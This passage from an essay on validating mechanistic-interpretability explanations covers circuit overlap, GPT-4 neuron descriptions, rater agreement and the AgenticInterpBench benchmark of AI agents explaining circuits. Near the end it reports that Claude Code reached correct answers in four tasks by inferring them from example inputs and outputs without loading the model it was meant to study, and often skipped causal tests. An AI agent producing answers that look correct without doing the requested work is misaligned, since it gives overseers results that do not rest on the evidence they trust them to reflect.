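The asymmetry in the first row makes sense because the category circuit is much larger. If a small circuit lay entirely inside a large one and contained 58% of the large one's components, their overlap would be 0.58. The large circuit would have everything needed for the small circuit's task, but the small circuit would lack 42% of the large one's components. Overlap can't capture this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions. Hanna and colleagues suggest weighting each edge by its importance, which would at least make a vital edge count more than a trivial one.

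Low overlap can also mislead. Bayat Makou and colleagues later found that their Pythia circuits were largely interchangeable despite their low overlap. Checking overlap with a published circuit can therefore reveal that a search has missed something, but researchers still have to run the circuit to find out whether the difference matters.

The same gap between matching the experts' list and reproducing its effect appears when a system looks up components by description. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) built a tool that stores statistics about a model's parts and retrieves them in answer to plain-language questions. When they used it to look for seven heads from the published IOI circuit, the top 30 results contained 41% of them on average, compared with 23% for 30 random heads. But patching the top seven results restored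 only 4% of the logit difference, compared with about 5% for seven random heads and 12% for the seven published heads.

### Descriptions that sound right

Written descriptions are harder to test than lists of components, because a vague description can seem to fit almost anything. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write a short description of each of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each description by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from it, then measuring how well the predictions correlated with the real activations. About 1,700 descriptions scored at least 0.8.

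Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of these top-scoring descriptions. They read each as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the description covers and nothing else. On average, the neuron was active on 64% of the examples that fitted its description, and the description covered 50% of the examples that activated the neuron. For instance, one neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. Among the 300, descriptions with higher GPT-4 scores were not more accurate (correlation −0.1).

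The original score missed these errors because it used only ten passages for each neuron, five with the strongest activations and five picked at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five strongest passages will all contain "2000" and fit the description. The mistake can show up only if a random passage contains "2001". If a share $p$ of passages does, the chance of that is

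$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

or about 0.5% if one passage in a thousand mentions the year. Huang and colleagues avoided this by generating examples from the description itself, so that "2001" was sure to come up.

Huang and colleagues also tested the descriptions with an interchange intervention. For a neuron that supposedly represents years, the model might complete "The year after 2023 is" with the neuron's value replaced by its value from a prompt about a different year. If the description is correct, the answer should change to match the other prompt. They found little or no evidence of such effects, even for the highest-scoring descriptions.

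This test is demanding because it requires one neuron out of 300,000 to carry a concept alone, when the model may spread the concept across many neurons or have backups for it. A description that fails may still be right about when the neuron is active, but the failure shows that a good description of a neuron's activity can't be assumed to explain the model's behaviour. Huang and colleagues themselves doubt that single neurons are the right unit to describe.

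### What raters can judge

People can rate explanations directly, which is closer to how explanations get used. Chouman and colleagues collected 612 sets of ratings of their tool's answers about two models, a face generator and an image classifier. Raters scored seven qualities from 1 to 5, including faithfulness, which here meant whether the answer accurately reflected the model's behaviour.

| Faithfulness rating | Beginners | Intermediate | Experts |
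|---|---|---|---|
| Face generator | 4.19 | 4.04 | 3.87 |
| Picture classifier | 4.33 | 3.96 | 3.90 |

Experts were more sceptical than beginners about both models. But only nine people rated each model, across all three levels of expertise, so one or two strict raters could account for much of the gap.

More seriously, the raters didn't agree with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.008 for ratings of the first model's faithfulness and −0.032 for the second's. Chouman and colleagues attribute this to experts being consistently stricter, and point out that about three-quarters of pairs of ratings were within one point.

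That figure is much weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because most ratings were high. Suppose raters ignored the answers and gave a 5 at random 35% of the time, a 4 40% of the time, a 3 20% and a 2 5%. Their average rating would be 4.05, and two of them would give the same rating 32.5% of the time and be within one point 78.5% of the time. Averaged over the seven qualities, the real figures for the face generator were 4.01, 32.1% and 78.4%. A steady gap of a third of a point between experts and beginners is also too small to hide strong agreement. The ratings show that people generally liked the answers, but contain almost no information about which answers were better.

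A reader can tell whether an answer is clear, but not whether it is faithful, meaning that a filter in a neural network does what the answer claims. For the picture classifier, Chouman and colleagues had good causal evidence: amplifying eight filters that the tool linked to a class changed the prediction to that class in 76.3% of trials, compared with 6.7% for random filters. For the face generator, they had only visual examples. The average faithfulness ratings were almost the same, at 4.06 and 4.03. The two sets of answers might be equally faithful, but nothing suggests that the ratings reflected the difference in evidence.

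These ratings concern answers about image models rather than circuits, so they don't show whether people would prefer circuit explanations that do well on swap tests. To find out, researchers would need to have people rate a set of explanations and then run swap tests on the same set. Some of the explanations should be deliberately wrong, because ratings are useful only if they are lower for false explanations.

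### Transformers with a mechanism built in

The third standard avoids human opinion by using circuits built from a known algorithm. Tracr, which produced two of the circuits that Shi and colleagues tested, compiles programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLPs can do. One of these programs computes the running proportion of "x" mentioned earlier, so the input (c, x, a) gives (0, 1/2, 1/3). In the resulting circuit, an MLP marks each "x" and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks. These roles are not in dispute because the compiler assigned them.

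Compiled weights look nothing like trained ones, though, and a method could succeed on them by exploiting their unusual neatness. InterpBench, a collection of small transformers, addresses this with strict interchange intervention training. This procedure trains a new transformer to have the same internal structure as the compiled one, using interchange interventions as part of the training:

1. Run the compiled model on a base input, with one component's activation copied from a source input, and record the output.
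2. Make the matching swap in the new transformer.
3. Adjust the new transformer's weights so that its output matches the recorded one.
4. Penalise any effect from components that have no counterpart in the program.

The resulting models have weights and activations much closer to those of ordinary trained transformers, according to Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*

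But the training procedure limits what these models can test. It rewards them for passing interchange tests, so their passing is weak evidence of how well the tests identify mechanisms in models trained only to predict text. The penalty in step 4 also discourages backup components outside the circuit. Backups cause much of the trouble with ablation and completeness in GPT-2, so a method could do well on InterpBench and still fail on models where backups are common.

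### An answer key for 84 circuits

Khan and colleagues turned 84 of these models into a benchmark called AgenticInterpBench. They traced each of the 163 circuit components back to the program and labeled its role with a one-word tag and a short description. They left out the two IOI models in InterpBench because an agent might have memorized the published answer. Their agent observed each component, proposed a role, and tested the proposal with interventions such as activation patching. If the test contradicted the proposal, the agent tried again, up to three times.

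| Model running the agent | Correct tags | Description quality (0 to 1) | Correct account of the whole task | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The tag scores look high partly because there are only five tags and some are much more common than others. Calling every component a "mapper" would be right 44% of the time. The benchmark has 43 attention components, which is also the combined number of "aggregators" and "routers". If those are the tags for attention, calling every attention component an aggregator and every MLP a mapper would be right 64% of the time without examining any of them. Qwen's 67% is barely above that, which fits its poor descriptions. The description scores are the better measure,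 and even the best is only 0.59.

Those scores come from two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which compared each description with the reference. Khan and colleagues kept the lower of the two scores. To check the judges, they had two people grade 68 descriptions independently, without knowing which model had written them. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement:

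| Agreement between | Component descriptions | Accounts of the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| The people and the language models | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Khan's graders agreed much more than Chouman's raters, whose agreement was near zero. The tasks and scales differ, but the most likely reason is that Khan's graders could compare each description with a correct answer. People seem to judge whether two descriptions mean the same thing far more reliably than whether one description is true.

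An answer key also lets researchers check whether running interventions improves explanations. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the share of tasks the agent described correctly fell for every model, by 14 points for Gemini, 10 for Claude, 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen. Some of the benefit may come from the extra attempts that testing allows rather than the tests themselves. Poor tests and failed code also limited the benefit. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half its code failed, so it often had no usable result.

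Researchers can grade an agent's answer against a known mechanism, but they also have to check how the agent reached it, because correct answers don't always come from good evidence. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, using the same underlying model as their own agent but no prescribed method. It described the whole task correctly as often as their agent did, about 77% of the time. But it ran a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model it was supposed to study.

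### From small models to Llama

The benchmark's circuits have an average of 1.94 components and never more than ten, so they are of little use for testing the weight-swap score. With 43 attention components spread over 84 circuits, few circuits can contain two heads with the same role, and fewer still can contain several groups of such heads. A suitable benchmark would need programs compiled so that several heads share each role, perhaps with different strengths and in different layers. Researchers could then test whether the true grouping has a higher silhouette score than one based on depth or importance.

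In their one comparison with an ordinary trained model, Khan and colleagues ran the agent on a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, and three people graded the descriptions.

| Model running the agent | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini wrote by far the worst descriptions of the Llama circuit's components, although it wrote the best ones on the benchmark. It often treated a component as causing the answer because the answer was visible in the component's output, even when interventions showed that the component had little effect. The Llama circuit contains several such components, along with redundant heads, while the small models were trained to avoid having influential components outside the circuit. Ten components in one circuit are too few to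 establish a general pattern, but they suggest that a ranking from semi-synthetic models may not hold for real ones.

The Llama test also lacked the benchmark's main advantage, which is that the correct roles are known because someone built the circuit. Khan and colleagues had to establish the roles themselves, using targeted interventions. The reference answer for a naturally trained model was therefore again an expert analysis, and it depended on the same kinds of test it would be needed to validate.
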